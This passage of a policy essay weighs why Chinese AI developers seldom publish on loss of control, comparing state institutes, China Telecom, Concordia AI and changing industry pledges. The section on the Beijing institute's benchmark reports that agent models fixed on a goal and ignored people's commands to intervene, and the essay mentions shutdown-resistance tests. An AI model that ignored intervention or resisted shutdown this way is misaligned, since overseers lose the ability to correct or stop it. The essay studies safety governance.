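The laboratory differs from DeepSeek in at least two ways: the state backs it, and it doesn't depend on selling AI models. Comparing only these two organisations can't show which difference matters. Finding organisations with only one of these features would help.

| | Sells AI models or services built on them | Does not depend on selling them |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed | China Telecom, China Mobile: signed pledges, no safety policy in the sources cited here | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance: publish on loss of control |
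| Private | DeepSeek, Z.AI, Alibaba and others: no known safety policy, but two documents written with or by Concordia AI | Concordia AI: publishes on loss of control |

The organisations that publish openly on loss of control are all in the right-hand column, whoever owns them. This fits commercial choice better than selective permission, but each cell contains only a few organisations. The cells containing DeepSeek and Shanghai AI Laboratory were the original puzzle, so only the other two, which contain Concordia AI and the state-owned telecoms companies, can help decide between the two explanations.

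The selective permission hypothesis has trouble explaining Concordia AI, which is private, says it takes no government money, and has written about loss of control for years. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that Concordia AI is protected by its official partners, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory and the ministry think tank CAICT. But a private company could look for such a partner too, and if having one is enough protection, a company that never looked has to some extent chosen its silence.

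The other reply, that Concordia AI has no chatbot for the regulator to delay, is more convincing, but it changes the hypothesis. The political risk would then come from having a product to register and have little to do with private ownership, so state-owned companies with products would face it too.

Concordia AI belongs in the right-hand column even though it sells consulting, because its income does not depend on convincing customers that a model of its own is safe.

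### Other state-backed institutes

Other state-backed bodies besides Shanghai AI Laboratory discuss loss of control, some in stronger language. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of safety tests that the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance published in February 2026. Most of the authors also work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution. One senior author, Yi Zeng, warned the UN Security Council in 2023 about human extinction.

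The tests include a category for "Catastrophic and Existential Risks", which covers loss of control, self-replication and superintelligent AI with the wrong goals. Tong and colleagues also complain that developers are still racing towards superintelligence despite repeated warnings. A reader who had read only the more restrained Shanghai framework would underestimate how much a state-backed institute can say.

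The Beijing institute tested 22 models, including some from DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. It found that models working as agents tended to fix on a goal and ignore commands from people trying to intervene, and that a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 with extra training for long reasoning was less safe on several measures than the ordinary version. So by early 2026 Chinese officials could read unflattering results about these companies' models, and none of the sources cited here reports that a company was harmed as a result. A company that published similar results itself would have revealed less than it might have feared, though officials could still treat a company's own disclosure differently from an outsider's finding.

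Other state-backed bodies are less alarmed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk of losing control of human-level AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Companies that are permitted to discuss a risk may therefore still do nothing about it, since a manager could find official support in such a report for spending the safety budget on something else.

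*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's CISS, reported that Chinese literature had no established definition of "loss of control" for AI. It distinguished between a system ceasing to follow rules or people's wishes and people losing the ability to manage the system. A company that wanted to write a threshold for loss of control in Chinese in 2025 would have had to work out part of the definition itself. That is a small obstacle for a company that can train a frontier model, but it may have mattered to a legal department that preferred to copy official wording.

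Evidence from these institutes cannot settle whether selective permission or commercial choice explains the companies' silence, because all of the institutes have state backing and none depends on selling models for its income. It does make the case against a blanket prohibition less dependent on Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Beijing institute's paper is particularly useful because it lists no author from Concordia AI.

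### China Telecom

State-owned developers that also sell AI are the most informative. They should be freer than DeepSeek to discuss loss of control if state backing makes the subject safe, but about as quiet as DeepSeek if commercial pressure keeps developers quiet.

China Telecom is the best-documented case. Jiang's *China Telecom say AI model with 1 trillion parameters trained* reports that the state-owned operator's AI institute, TeleAI, has trained a trillion-parameter model on Chinese chips. China Telecom also has a commercial reason to build models. MERICS's *Chinese telcos join rush to build AI models despite chip shortage* reports that China Telecom and the other two big state operators were each spending more than 10 billion yuan on AI servers and on offering language models as a service.

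TeleAI published a long report on its newest models in July 2025, the same month as the Shanghai framework. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) describes how the institute collected data, trained the models and tested them on mathematics, coding and tool use. Its table of contents has no section on safety, although TeleAI released the weights of models with up to 115 billion parameters for anyone to download.

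The next generation ranged from 105 billion parameters to more than a trillion. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) doesn't have a safety section either, but the omission means less because the report is mainly about the computing infrastructure.

TeleAI does employ safety researchers. In December 2025, *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark with twelve categories of risk, based partly on Chinese regulations and a national standard, and tested fourteen models, none of them from China Telecom's own TeleChat series. The categories include political risk, pornography, harm to minors and cybersecurity, but not loss of control. TeleAI's researchers worked on the risks that regulators had listed, so a shortage of safety researchers is a poor explanation for the missing category.

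China Telecom has come closer to the subject when acting with other organizations. Its AI subsidiary and China Mobile both signed the industry pledge of December 2024 alongside DeepSeek, Zhipu and other private firms. In September 2025 China Telecom released a white paper on the security of AI agents with Huawei, Ant Group, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025). The white paper shows that private companies as well as state-owned ones could put their names to a document about misbehaving agents, at least when a police institute did so too. It is about the industry, however, and is not a policy for TeleChat.

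China Telecom's apparent silence gives commercial choice some support. If, for illustration, a state-owned developer had a 50 per cent chance of staying silent under selective permission and an 80 per cent chance under commercial choice, its silence would move the ratio of selective permission to commercial choice from 1:2 to 1:3.2. The effect is modest because a state-owned company that is allowed to speak may still not want to.

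There are reasons to discount even this evidence. China Telecom may not have been close enough to the frontier to need a frontier policy. Wang and colleagues claimed in mid-2025 that their best model outperformed GPT-4o and o1-mini, which OpenAI had released the year before. MERICS notes that the state operators' cloud customers are mainly government bodies and other state-owned companies. These customers probably care more about forbidden content than about an agent that resists shutdown. State ownership might also make managers more cautious, since the heads of large state companies owe their jobs to the party. A state-owned developer with a frontier model and many private customers would be a better test, but the sources cited here don't describe one.

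### Other differences between the laboratory and the companies

Even without any political difference, the laboratory had more reason to write a framework than DeepSeek did. As a research institute, it can use a framework to justify its funding. The same document would have restricted DeepSeek's main product.

Revenue also makes publishing easier for the laboratory than for a company. The laboratory loses no money when one of Alibaba's models gets a red-zone result, but Alibaba might have to delay a release that its cloud business was counting on. This would be true in any country, so the laboratory's willingness to publish is little evidence of what a Chinese company would do if it felt politically safe.

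The laboratory also writes partly for foreign readers. It helped to found the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the government backed mainly because it wanted China to take part in global discussions, according to an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The analysis also concluded that economic growth was the government's more immediate priority. A framework that foreign researchers recognise helps China take part in those discussions. The government doesn't need seven more from companies for this, and it might prefer that they spend their time on products.

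This could be true without anyone threatening the companies. Officials may encourage a few institutes to speak to the outside world and have no opinion about whether DeepSeek does. To outsiders, that would look the same as selective permission.

### One organisation behind three documents

Concordia AI helped write the Shanghai framework and Z.AI's framework for open-weight models, and it wrote the assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are the three main documents in the debate about whether Chinese developers can discuss loss of control, but they are not independent evidence. All three could exist because one small organisation cares about the subject and is good at finding partners.

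This is why the calculation above treats the two November documents as one event. Counting them separately, with chances of 20 and 50 per cent each time, would multiply the ratio by 2.5 twice and make commercial choice look more than twelve times as likely as selective permission, instead of five times. Most of that extra confidence would come from counting Concordia AI's efforts twice.

The partners' decisions are more independent than the texts, because Z.AI and DeepSeek could each have refused. But they may have agreed for a reason that has little to do with companies in general, such as trust in Concordia AI's staff or its good relations with officials. If so, the November documents show what a company can do with Concordia AI's help, but are weaker evidence of what Moonshot or ByteDance could do without it.

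The people who test Chinese models for severe risks often know one another. Concordia AI and FAR.AI, for example, held a workshop on open-weight models in Shanghai in 2026, and Tse and colleagues thank its participants. FAR.AI's criticism of DeepSeek's safeguards is still separate from Concordia AI's, because FAR.AI did its own tests.

### When politics becomes a business cost

Politics and business, treated so far as rival explanations, can together keep a company silent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safety policy would cost a company 10 million yuan in tests and staff and bring in 12 million yuan from foreign customers. Publishing it would gain the company 2 million. But its managers also think there is a 2 per cent chance that the policy will annoy an official and delay the next model, at a cost of 200 million yuan. The expected cost of that delay is 4 million yuan, so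 the company stays silent because it would expect to lose 2 million by publishing.

In this example nobody has forbidden anything, and the managers have made an ordinary commercial decision. Yet the company would have published if there had been no political risk, or if foreign customers had been worth 5 million yuan more. The political and commercial explanations are both correct, but people had to choose between them in the earlier calculation, so it had no category for such a company.

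The example also shows that the claim that the laboratory and the companies face the same limits overlooked how much each could lose by testing them. Even if the official were equally likely to take offence at a framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory, the laboratory would have much less to lose, because it has no 200-million-yuan product waiting for approval.

Uncertainty makes this worse, because a company that has to guess which statements will cause trouble will also withhold some that would not. Official signals to the companies have been mixed. After seventeen companies signed the December 2024 pledge, CAICT asked them to describe by 15 March 2025 how they were carrying it out. Concordia AI reported that CAICT mentioned OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies and encouraged the companies to share their own methods of evaluating risk. This strongly suggested that a state institute considered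 such policies acceptable, although companies could share their methods with CAICT without publishing them.

The wording of the pledge then changed. In the original, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), companies promised to assess risks such as "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) replaced those words with a reference to misuse in high-risk situations. The new version came out at the same conference as the Shanghai framework.

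No source cited here explains why the text for companies dropped "uncontrollable elements" and was narrowed to misuse, so the change deserves little weight. It looks like selective permission, since a state-backed laboratory discusses loss of control, but an editor may just have been shortening a long sentence. The original phrase was also vague and could have meant a minor robot malfunction.

The companies' choice of pledges is just as ambiguous. The organisers of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit in May 2024, and a Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary argued that the companies' absence did not necessarily mean they lacked interest. Only three signed, far fewer than later joined the domestic pledge. The others may have preferred the domestic pledge because its Chinese sponsor made it politically safer, or because it asked less of them. It had both advantages,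 so its popularity doesn't show which one they cared about.

Politics also affects which safety work a company pays for. According to China Media Project, ten of the seventeen signatories contributed to the safety standards that took effect in November 2025. Sample questions linked to those standards test, among other things, whether a model treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. A sensible manager will staff the tests that regulators require before any test of shutdown resistance, even if nobody in the company is afraid to discuss loss of control.

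Regulators could reduce the political risk of publishing, without requiring anyone to publish, by stating in writing that they will not hold a company's published safety tests against it when it registers a model. If several companies then published policies within a few months, fear of officials had probably been holding them back. If none did, the commercial explanation would be much more plausible than it is now.
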